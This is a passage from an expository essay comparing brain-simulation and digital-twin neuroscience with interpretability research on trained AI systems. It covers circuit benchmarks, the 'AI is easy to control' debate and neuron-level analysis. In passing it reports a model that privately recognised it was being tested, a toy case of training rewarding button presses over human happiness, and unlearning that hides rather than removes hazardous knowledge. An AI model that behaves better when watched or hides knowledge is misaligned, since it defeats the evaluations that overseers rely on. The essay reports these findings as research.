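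Researchers have also started from ordinary trained networks simple enough to work out in full. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The network had not stored the answers as a list. It represented each number as an angle, using its sine and cosine, and combined them with rules from school trigonometry such as

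cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Adding angles wraps around after a full circle, just as adding hours does on a clock. This explanation covers every pair of numbers, and it shows that people can sometimes find an algorithm that nobody programmed into the network. But the network was small and had only one mathematical task.

### How often current methods find the answer

On a somewhat larger network, automatic methods find only some of the right components. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tests them on GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers had earlier identified the attention heads that produce "Mary". The three best methods each found nine or ten of the 15 heads in the reference set. ACDC, a slower method, found two.

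The circuits' performance did not show which one was closest to the reference. The three best methods all passed one test of whether their circuit could restore the behaviour. But when the researchers switched off everything outside the circuit, the scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.22, and the method that had found the most reference heads scored lowest. The reference could also be wrong, since people found that circuit rather than building it in. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines the problem partly on InterpBench's networks, by counting how often the usual score ranks the worse of two candidate circuits higher.

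Once a circuit has been found, it still has to be explained. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the locations of 84 known circuits from InterpBench and asked them to describe what each component does and what task the whole circuit performs. The models could inspect a component, propose a role for it, and write and run code to test the proposal. The researchers then tried three of the models on a ten-component addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model.

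| Model | Component roles correct | Tasks identified | Code that ran | Llama components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

These results are better than anything Jonas and Kording obtained, but the task was much easier. The known circuits have two components on average, and the models did not have to find them. The models chose each component's role from five labels, and always choosing the most common label would have been right 44% of the time. When the models described a component in their own words, none scored above 0.59 out of 1.

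Identifying the task is weak evidence that a model understood the circuit, because the models were given five examples of its inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without their step-by-step procedure. It identified as many tasks as the same model did with the procedure, but it intervened to test a cause in only 15 cases, and in four cases it never loaded the network.

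The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted what they had observed, but made mistakes when testing those roles. In one circuit, an MLP checks each word separately against a list of spam keywords. One model proposed that the MLP combined information from earlier words, then designed a test that ignored this part of the proposal. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Better models will probably make fewer coding errors, but that alone would not make them choose the right test.

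Success on the benchmark's artificial circuits may not carry over to real models. Gemini identified the most tasks in the artificial circuits, but it got seven of the ten real components in Llama wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. A researcher who took the tuning curves of the 6502's transistors as evidence of what the transistors do would make the same mistake.

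*Pando* (2026) uses a test closer to understanding as defined at the start, the ability to work out new cases. It trains language models to make decisions by a hidden set of yes-or-no rules, then tests whether an agent with interpretability tools can predict decisions on new inputs better than one that sees only earlier inputs and outputs. The rules are in the weights rather than in a prompt, where a tool could simply read them. The paper reports negative results and argues that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to cope with real audits.

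Test networks also differ in how easy they are to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that this depends strongly on how they were trained, so a method's score on one collection may not carry over to another. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the field has no widely accepted benchmarks, and it is still an open question whether explanations of this kind have an objectively correct answer. A compiled network does have a correct answer, which is the program it was compiled from. An ordinary trained network may have no equally short program, though Lindsay thinks it is reasonable to expect some description more compact than a list of all its weights and activity.

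## Models trained on brain recordings: prediction without explanation

Neuroscientists increasingly use trained networks as models of the brain, even though these networks are hard to explain. They record how neurons respond to films or sounds, then train an artificial network to predict the responses. Researchers call the result a digital twin. Unlike Blue Brain's models, it is not made of model neurons and synapses, and nearly every number in it is a free parameter. The main reason to trust it is that it predicts recordings it was not trained on.

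The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the methods behind large language models will also work for the brain, with models that keep improving as the data grow. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink each released or began building such models in 2026, which they call foundation models. A foundation model is a large network that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

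### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. The team recorded from about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched films on a monitor. The mice carried a gene that makes excitatory neurons glow more brightly when active, and a microscope measured the glow between six and seven times a second. That is too slow to show single spikes, and the method left out inhibitory neurons, so the twin predicts only the smoothed activity of excitatory neurons.

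The network has four parts. One uses the position of the eye to work out what the mouse sees of the screen, and another converts the mouse's running speed and pupil size into a measure of how alert it is. Both feed the core, which passes small filters over the film across space and time, keeps a memory of earlier frames, and produces 512 features for each place in the image. The last part, the readout, assigns each neuron a place in the image and a set of 512 weights, and predicts the neuron's response from the weighted sum of the features at that place.

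Wang and colleagues trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice. The readout weights alone add up to nearly 34 million free parameters, whereas Hay and colleagues' model of a single cell had 22. Sharing the core makes sense because visual neurons in different mice respond similarly, so the network can learn what they have in common from all the data and learn only the differences separately for each mouse.

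To test this, the researchers froze the core and fitted the other three parts to four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of film. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the neurons' real responses to films the network had not seen. Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron's response to the same film varies from one showing to the next. The researchers therefore divided each correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach.

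With less than 30 minutes of film, the median score was above 0.65 in all four mice. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour to do as well. A score of 0.65 means that the model accounts for roughly 42% (0.65 squared) of the variation that a perfect model could predict, so for a typical neuron, more than half of that variation is still unaccounted for. When trained on the same data, Wang and colleagues' network scored 25 to 46% higher than the previous best model.

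Most of the improvement came from the quantity of data. Removing the part of the model that corrects for eye position lowered accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing the part that handles behaviour lowered it by 2.8%. More recordings and a larger network may raise accuracy further without any new idea about how the cortex works.

### New stimuli and anatomy

A model can predict well on one kind of film for the wrong reason. Suppose a neuron responds only to vertical edges, and its response is 2a, where a is the strength of the edge. If brightness b always equals a in the training films, the formulas 2a, 2b and a + b all fit perfectly. They also fit any new film of the same kind, so testing on more such films cannot show which formula is right. Testing with a dark edge would distinguish them, because when a is 1 and b is 0, they predict responses of 2, 0 and 1.

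Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the twin on still images and on four kinds of artificial pattern, such as flashing dots and drifting stripes, none of which had appeared in training. For the stripes, the twins with the shared core reached a median score above 0.55 after 16 minutes of film, while the networks trained on a single mouse again needed over an hour. The score is lower than for films but still good, which makes it less likely that the twin relies mainly on coincidences in the training films.

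Wang and colleagues then tested whether a twin contained information about anatomy. They used data from the MICrONS project, whose researchers had recorded the responses of more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then mapped the same cubic millimetre of its brain with an electron microscope. They fitted a twin to the recordings and gave each neuron's 512 readout weights to a simple statistical classifier. The classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with an average accuracy of 68% (chance was 25%). When it sorted excitatory cells into 11 types, its accuracy was 32% (chance was 9%).

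The classifier for cell types might have detected only noise in the recordings, because different types lie at different depths and deeper cells give noisier recordings. To check, the researchers gave another classifier the depth of each neuron and found that adding the readout weights improved it significantly. The weights therefore carry information about cell type, though some of the 32% may still come from depth.

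The twin has mainly fidelity of activity, one of the four kinds described earlier. It has no ion channels, dendrites or synapses, and its simulated neurons do not influence one another, since each prediction depends only on the film and the mouse's behaviour. Deleting 10,000 neurons from the trained twin would not change the predictions for the rest. Isbister and colleagues' experiment of cutting the connections from layer 4 is impossible in such a model, because its simulated neurons are not connected to one another.

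### Finding what a neuron responds to

A twin does allow a much wider search for the stimuli that excite a neuron. Experimenters have traditionally used simple patterns, such as bars at different angles, because they cannot try every image. There are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and even at ten images a second an experimenter can show only 36,000 in an hour.

The simplest search varies a single quantity, such as orientation. Wang and colleagues took the twins of three mice, trained only on films, and showed them moving noise patterns with different orientations to find the angle each simulated neuron preferred. They validated the results against measurements of about 30,000 neurons in the living mice. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences in the twin, the median difference between the predicted and measured angles was 4 degrees. For the 43% with at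 least moderate preferences, it was 7 degrees. The angles run from 0 to 180 degrees, so random guesses would miss by 45 degrees on average.

Researchers can also use a twin to search for a whole image that is predicted to make a neuron fire at a chosen rate. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, a study of monkeys, starts with an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's predicted firing rate. The program then changes all the pixels slightly to bring the predicted rate closer to the chosen one, and repeats the process until it reaches that rate. No one can do this with a living neuron, because the brain does not supply the equations needed to calculate how each pixel should change.

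However, the image may exploit an error in the network and fail to excite the real neuron. Researchers therefore use an inception loop, in which they record from an animal, train a network, use it to create images and show them to the same neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* applies this method to thousands of neurons in the upper layers of the mouse's primary visual cortex. The researchers first recorded responses to 5,100 natural images. They then looked for invariances, which are changes to an image that a neuron ignores.

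A single best image would reveal little more than a tuning curve, and the study of transistors in the 6502 showed how misleading tuning curves can be. Comparing different images that all excite the same neuron is more informative, because it separates what has to be present from what can vary. The "bipartite" in the title refers to neurons whose receptive field, the part of the scene they respond to, has two portions. To excite the neuron, one portion must contain a fixed pattern, while the other can contain a texture in many positions. The researchers suggest that this may help the brain pick out features from complex backgrounds.

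They then combined the MICrONS twin, which provided a measure of every neuron's invariance, with the wiring diagram of the same mouse, which had been mapped separately by microscope. Neurons in the upper layers tended to be more invariant than the neurons that send them signals. This would be expected if a neuron responds to a texture regardless of its exact position because it adds up inputs from several neurons that each respond to one position. That would be a mechanism stated in terms of real connections, and experimenters could test it by silencing some of the inputs.

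Creating images is also a demanding way to compare models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models appeared to predict activity in monkeys' visual cortex equally well. Differences emerged only when researchers used the models to create images intended to set a neuron's firing to precise levels and showed those images to the monkeys. As with the edge and its brightness, ordinary images had not revealed how the models differed.

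### One black box for another

The cognitive scientists Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* that this predictive success does not amount to understanding. Like Einevoll and colleagues, they cite Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the motions of the planets accurately but was wrong about their cause. They add a modern example, in which researchers trained a network on artificial orbits generated by Newton's laws. The network predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, so it had apparently not found the laws, although they are short and determined every orbit in the training data. If a network can miss a mechanism that simple, accurate predictions of brain activity give little reason to think that a model has found the brain's mechanisms.

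Their other main example is Centaur, a network trained to predict what people choose in hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicts the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models. But critics showed that it sometimes remained accurate when they withheld the task description, because it could rely on regularities in the sequence of choices. People cannot decide that way, since they need to know what the task is.

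Serre and Pavlick accept that the mouse twin's weights partly match the anatomy, but they do not think this reveals how the circuits compute. In their view, even a twin that nobody could distinguish from the real brain would have passed only a test of prediction, and scientists would risk replacing one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026).

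The usual reply is that the model, even if it is a second black box, is much easier to study than the brain. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a digital twin outlives its mouse, so researchers can keep testing what is in effect the same animal indefinitely. They could also run millions of tests in parallel, finishing years of work in hours.

This is a good reason to build twins, but it does not answer the objection, because Jonas and Kording could also run as many experiments as they liked on their simulated chip. A twin of this kind also allows only some experiments. It can show what would happen if the film were different, which makes it useful for explanation in Woodward's sense, but it cannot show what would happen if a class of inhibitory cell stopped working. Blue Brain's models are better suited to that question, even though they predict individual neurons' responses less directly.

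Pavlick seems to accept that a black box can sometimes help, and the remark would be too strong if it meant otherwise. Pavlick told the Herald that a theory of the AI system would become "an interesting candidate theory" of what happens in people. Researchers would then have to test it on brains. Pavlick thinks it extremely unlikely that the system and the brain work in exactly the same way, and expects some shared mechanisms and some quite different ones. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues similarly that researchers must find a language model's mechanisms and alter them before they can learn about cognition from it.

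Some researchers have begun simplifying these models to understand how they work. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes networks fitted to 14,504 neurons in six mice, each shown at least 32,000 images. The researchers replaced a network that had four layers of filters with two-layer models small enough to fit to one neuron at a time. This resembles removing detail from a simulation until the behaviour disappears. If a small model predicts a neuron's responses nearly as well as a large one, the rest of the large model was not needed to account for that neuron, and people have a much better chance of understanding the small model.

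Networks trained on recorded speech also predict brain activity well in people listening to someone talk, and some researchers treat them as models of how people perceive speech. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Mesgarani, 2026) tested why the predictions work, using electrodes inside the skulls of people who listened to a podcast. Familiar features of speech, such as its frequencies, phonemes, grammar and meaning, accounted for most of the match between three such networks and brain activity. The networks also captured some information about meaning that the simpler sound features did not explain, and larger networks captured more of it. These results explain much of why the networks predict brain activity, but not how the brain extracts the features.

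It is uncertain whether such simplification will work for larger models. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* notes, as a hopeful sign, that these models generalise across animals and related tasks. They could not do this if every brain's activity followed its own rules, so there must be shared patterns to find. But the essay argues that these patterns probably can't be expressed as simply as Newton's laws, which explain why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. It compares a model with too many parameters to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that was useless because it was as large as the empire it depicted. Bonini's paradox describes the same problem in assembled simulations.

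The essay also accepts that a model nobody understands could still be useful, for example by showing which neurons to stimulate to move a brain out of a diseased state.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a project to build a model of this kind for the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, an average of 140 hours each. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the project. Stanford has not disclosed the sum.

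The participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them, first in one scanner and then in another. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, explains that the team needs both because a powerful magnetic resonance scanner shows where activity occurs but is poor at showing when, while a helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons is accurate to the millisecond but poor at showing where. Ten experimental campaigns will each add another area of mental life to a single model. In mid-November, the team was still waiting for an ethics board to let it recruit participants.

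Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model required to match both kinds of recording and the participants' behaviour will represent brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure. The team expects that detail to rival what electrodes inside the brain would show.

Two blurred measurements can, in principle, be combined to recover detail that neither provides alone. If two groups of neurons have activities x and y, a scanner that records only x + y cannot separate them, but adding a second instrument that records x + 2y makes it possible to solve for both. However, a cubic millimetre of cortex, about the smallest volume that the scanner can resolve, holds more than 10,000 neurons. Two instruments give far too few equations for that many unknowns, so most of the detail would have to come from the model's own assumptions.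 Frégnac warned about predictions of this kind when the Human Brain Project used them to fill gaps in its data. The model could be tested directly against recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

The project is also meant to predict how the brain responds to interventions. Its modelling lead, Daniel Yamins, told Chan that the aim is to find where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased to a healthy state. This is harder than predicting responses to films because the planned scans record brain activity without changing it. If two regions are always active together, the first may drive the second, or a third may drive both. The recordings could look the same in either case, but stimulating the first region would affect the second only if the first drives it. Precise timing sometimes helps distinguish the two cases, but Jonas and Kording found that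 a method based on timing linked parts of the chip that work independently.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful, and neuroscientists disagree about the whole approach. In *The Journal of Neuroscience* that month, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too. The Stanford model will have no body, and although its participants speak and make choices, they cannot walk, reach for things or explore while lying in a scanner.

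The word "twin" is also open to some doubt. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, the engineer Ruohan Zhang argues that a twin has to represent a specific person and stay connected to that person's brain through new data. On this view, how much of a living brain researchers can observe matters more than how many neurons they can simulate. A model trained on 100 people would qualify only if the team also fitted it to individuals, as Wang and colleagues did with their mice.

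### Compared with the promises of 2005 and 2013

The new project's website describes "a digital observatory for the human brain" and promises the most detailed and accurate models of their kind ever attempted. Markram used a similar image in 2012, when he compared his simulated brain to a telescope. All three projects promised a single model that would bring together scattered knowledge, deepen scientists' understanding of the brain and eventually help patients. In each case, the builders expected to build the model first and gain understanding from it.

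Markram set dates for a complete simulated brain, including 2023 for a human one, but the Stanford team has given only a data collection target and no date for a finished brain. It presents medical uses as a longer-term aim. It also does not need to know the strength of every synapse, the gap in the data that critics of the Human Brain Project complained about most. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that when Blue Brain began, there was no computational model even of a worm, whereas researchers now have reconstructions of insect brains and much richer data from mammals.

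The new project will also be easier to judge. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project could each redefine success as building tools, partly because nobody had agreed on what a finished simulation would have to do. Stanford plans to test its model on conditions held back from training and on other laboratories' data, and to compare it with simpler models. If the team releases its data and code as promised, outsiders will be able to see whether a simpler model predicts brain activity just as well. Even if the model disappoints, the recordings could be valuable, as the Human Brain Project's atlases were.

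In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) draws lessons from predictions that leading neuroscientists made in 2014. One is that good governance and a clear vision matter, and that outsiders can often recognise them early. By that standard, Stanford's plan for testing predictions is a good sign, but its undisclosed budget is not. Another lesson is that turning neuroscience into treatments remains hard, which is a reason for caution about Stanford's medical promises.

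The team also says its model will help "reverse engineer fundamental principles" of how neural circuits are connected and how they work, but its published plan includes no test of that. Researchers could test it by writing down the principles they had found by studying the model, using them to predict the brain's response to a new task without running the model, and comparing the accuracy of those predictions with the model's.

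## Whether the lesson applies to trained AI systems

AI developers already have the system they want to study, as a set of weights that they can copy, run and alter, so they do not need to build a simulation of it. In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that this access makes AI much easier to control than people or animals.

### The white-box argument

Belrose first put the argument in writing in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research. It starts with parents and animal trainers, who have to correct misbehaviour in what Belrose calls a black box. Parents cannot see which neurons are firing in a child's brain, how they are connected, or how strongly. They can only set examples, reward and punish, and the child may do the opposite of what they intended. If they could observe and modify everything in the brain, they could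 calculate which synapses to change, and by how much, to get the behaviour they wanted.

Developers can do this with an artificial neural network because it is a computer program and they have "full read-write access" to it. Belrose therefore calls it a white box. Developers choose a measure of how well the network is doing. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that measure, for all the weights at once. The developers shift every weight slightly in the direction that improves the measure, and repeat the process many times. This is called gradient descent.

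Belrose considers gradient descent almost impossible to trick, because it takes into account everything the network computes when updating it. If a system were secretly planning to kill its developers, the plan would contribute nothing to its score, and training would tend to replace it with something simpler.

Belrose and Pope developed the argument in a joint essay, *AI is easy to control*. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes it at length in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). According to Byrnes, Belrose and Pope add that developers control everything a system sees or reads, and that they can repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the system's memory each time so that it cannot adapt to what they are doing. The essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

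### Shaping behaviour without explaining it

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected that there is a huge gap between having a system's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope argued that directly adjusting a system's weights controls it better than rewarding and punishing it from outside, even if the people doing so have "no idea how the system functions internally".

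The history of brain simulation is not evidence against that claim, because nobody trained Blue Brain's cortex to do anything, and people can often shape something without being able to explain it. Byrnes gives the example of a breeder who selects for cabbages that need less water. The breeder gets them, but if the stalks also turn out a strange colour, finding out why may take decades of research.

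Byrnes would like everyone to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box", since both sides could agree on the underlying facts. Anyone with a language model's weights can view all of them and run gradient descent, which nobody can do with a mouse. But if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, explaining satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, when an aeroplane reliably pitches to the left in low air pressure, its designers can soon explain why. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the essay, was more hopeful and expected a fairly rigorous method for answering such questions about models in less than ten years.

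Shaping a system without understanding it becomes risky when the system meets a situation that its training did not cover. Sam Marks, another commenter, agrees that white-box access is an advantage, but describes a case in which it may not be enough. Suppose that during training a person presses a thumbs-up button whenever the system has made them happy. Let a be 1 if the person is happy and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if someone presses the button and 0 if not. In the simplest possible system,

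value = w₁a + w₂b

where the value is how good the system takes an outcome to be. The developers want it to be 1 when the person is happy and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0. In training, a and b are always equal, and when both are 1 the squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The gradient is −2 for each weight. If the developers move each weight by a quarter of that amount in the direction that reduces the error, both weights rise to 0.5. The value is then exactly right in every training case, and there is nothing left to correct. But if someone presses the button while the person is unhappy, the system puts the value at 0.5 instead of 0.

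The calculation included every weight, as Belrose says it does, but the training data contained no evidence against w₂. Anyone can find the fault in this example by reading the two weights, but to find one in a language model with billions of weights, developers have to think of the right test or find a way to work out what the weights do.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied "unlearning", training meant to make language models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The training lowered the models' scores on questions about the subject, but most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining individual neurons helped to show how.

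Belrose, replying to Byrnes, pointed out that developers have means of control besides gradient descent. They can cut a system's reasoning short, make it explain itself in words or return it to an earlier state. These methods are useful, but developers still need to know when to use them.

### A complete model from the start

People who expect white-box access to bring understanding are also claiming that people can explain whatever they can inspect and change at will. Markram's case for brain simulation depended on the same claim. AI developers start with the kind of complete, running model that Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project hoped to produce, yet by Byrnes's account they still could not say why it answered "apple". If brain simulation had succeeded, its builders might also have been unable to explain what their model did.

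The strength of this counterargument depends on how similar the two cases are, and AI developers are much better off in several ways. They know their model's weights exactly. When Blue Brain's model departed from a recording, the cause might have been borrowed data or artificial input. Neither can be the cause when someone tests an explanation of a language model on the model itself, so if the prediction fails, the explanation or the test is wrong.

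But a copy of the weights does not include the system's surroundings. An AI agent that spends hours using software and exchanging messages with other agents behaves as it does partly because of that software and those messages, so researchers who want to repeat an episode have to recreate them too. The weights may also change. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to keep learning as they work, as brains do, so the results of an experiment might no longer hold after the system had read that day's news. Belrose answered that developers could let the system learn during their experiments and see what happens. That would help, but there is no limit to what the system might learn, so the experiments could not cover all of it.

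Experiments on trained networks also take far less computation. Researchers would need a separate run for every neuron they removed from Blue Brain's model, whereas backpropagation estimates the effect of a small change to each weight in a network in a single calculation. This method can still miss components that can replace each other. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce some behaviour, so the output is a + b − ab, and both a and b are 1. The gradients for a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, so both are 0. Neither component appears to matter, although removing both would abolish the behaviour. Researchers therefore still need to decide which combinations to test.

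The reviewers of Blue Brain's model complained that it did nothing useful to a rat. A language model, by contrast, writes programs and answers questions, so researchers have plenty of definite behaviour to explain, and they know what its developers trained it to do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can also measure, replicate and manipulate both a model's training and its internal operations, which they cannot do with a brain.

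Knowing a network's training goal is not enough to explain how the network works. The same paper describes "grokking", which a researcher discovered after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. For a long time the network gets its training examples right only because it has memorised them, and it fails on new ones. Then it suddenly begins to get the new ones right as well. The goal and the network's success on the training examples stay the same throughout, but the mechanism changes completely.

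Like the brain, a trained AI system is hard to explain because it is large and because nobody designed its structure. The second difficulty is probably worse. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, but according to Byrnes, the people who work on it can often explain a strange behaviour within minutes. They divided the program into named parts with separate jobs. Training doesn't label the parts of an AI system, and it doesn't have to keep different jobs in different places.

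A large network can still have a simple structure. Gao and Ganguli simulated a network of 5,000 neurons whose 25 million possible connections followed a simple pattern. The pattern confined the network's activity to six dimensions, so six numbers were enough to describe the state of all 5,000 neurons. A standard method could recover those dimensions from the network's spontaneous activity. But Gao and Ganguli had built the pattern in, whereas researchers studying a trained network have to find out whether it has one.

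The brain projects never had a faithful model of a brain, so their failure to explain the brain does not show how much a faithful model would have helped. Their history gives reasons to doubt that access to a system is enough to explain it, but it does not test that idea. Researchers have been testing it on trained AI systems for several years.

### Following one answer through a model

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a method for following a language model's computation step by step. Individual neurons in such models seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, which made the computation hard to follow. The researchers therefore trained a second set of components to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons, using many more units but with only a few active at a time. These units, called features, are easier to name. Replacing the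 perceptrons with the new components gives a "replacement model". For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature drives the later ones and draw the result as a graph.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method that year to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in public use. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these activated features that favour the word "Austin". The model was therefore not relying only on how often Dallas and Austin occur together in text, although the graph also showed a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin.

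The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added features for California, taken from a similar prompt about a Californian city. The model answered "Sacramento". This explanation is short enough to remember, and it is good by Woodward's standard because it identifies an intermediate step and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes it.

That example is just one prompt, though, and Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. The method also takes as given which parts of the text the attention heads attend to, so it cannot explain a behaviour that depends mainly on why they attend to those parts.

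The replacement model is also only an approximation, so using it brings back the problem of fidelity that having the exact weights had removed. Sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool of the same family, show how serious this problem can be. They approximate the activity at one layer of a model as a combination of a few features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best of them into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Features that explain the approximation may therefore leave out much of what makes the original model perform well.

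### Reading single neurons

Researchers trained these substitutes because they thought the neurons were unreadable, and some now think that was a mistake. The usual theory, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to store unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped produce the evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread that evidence.

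The essay reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements that kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% were. For Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

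On this view, many neurons that seem to do several things began by doing one and expanded from there. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In other cases, the tool used to study the neuron gave a misleading picture. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the preceding words. Researchers then noticed that the neuron often fires when the next word is going to be "boat".

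Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. The work seems to be controversial in the field, judging by the headline of The Information's article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, was interested in the work while his company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

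Jonas and Kording also named the transistors of the 6502 by what they responded to, and the names were misleading. The new work can address this problem because each neuron in a multilayer perceptron adds a fixed pattern to the model's running state, in proportion to how active it is. Researchers can therefore see what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap changed models' behaviour by adding the patterns of chosen neurons, which worked about as well as methods that require training. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

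These are causal tests, which the tuning curves of transistors never passed. But a list of what every neuron does still does not explain how millions of them together produce an answer. Goodfire's researchers have some evidence that not all of them matter at once. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply posted under the pseudonym testingthewaters (2026), reports that when they switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because error falls so slowly as computing power increases that a small rise may undo a good deal of training. The reply also says that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, and that one of the original purposes of such research was to anticipate harmful behaviour, including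 in situations unlike anything in the training data. Labels based on the text that has activated a neuron so far may not be much of a guide to behaviour in those situations.

### Translating activity into words

A newer approach translates a model's internal state into ordinary language instead of listing its parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn a list of internal values into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the values. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing values close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

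Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods, which was necessary because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Two copies that learn together could in principle end up using a private code.

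Another tool, the Jacobian lens, makes direct use of white-box access. It is named after the Jacobian, a table that records how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives a single rule for converting the activity at a middle layer into the words it makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters, calculates a table for each one and learns to ignore the clusters that give poor results. It more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

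Both tools are better at showing what a model represents at a given moment than how it computed that representation. Someone who could read the number in each of the 6502's registers would know a lot about a running program, and could catch it doing something it shouldn't, without knowing how the chip adds.

### Giving up on a full account, for now

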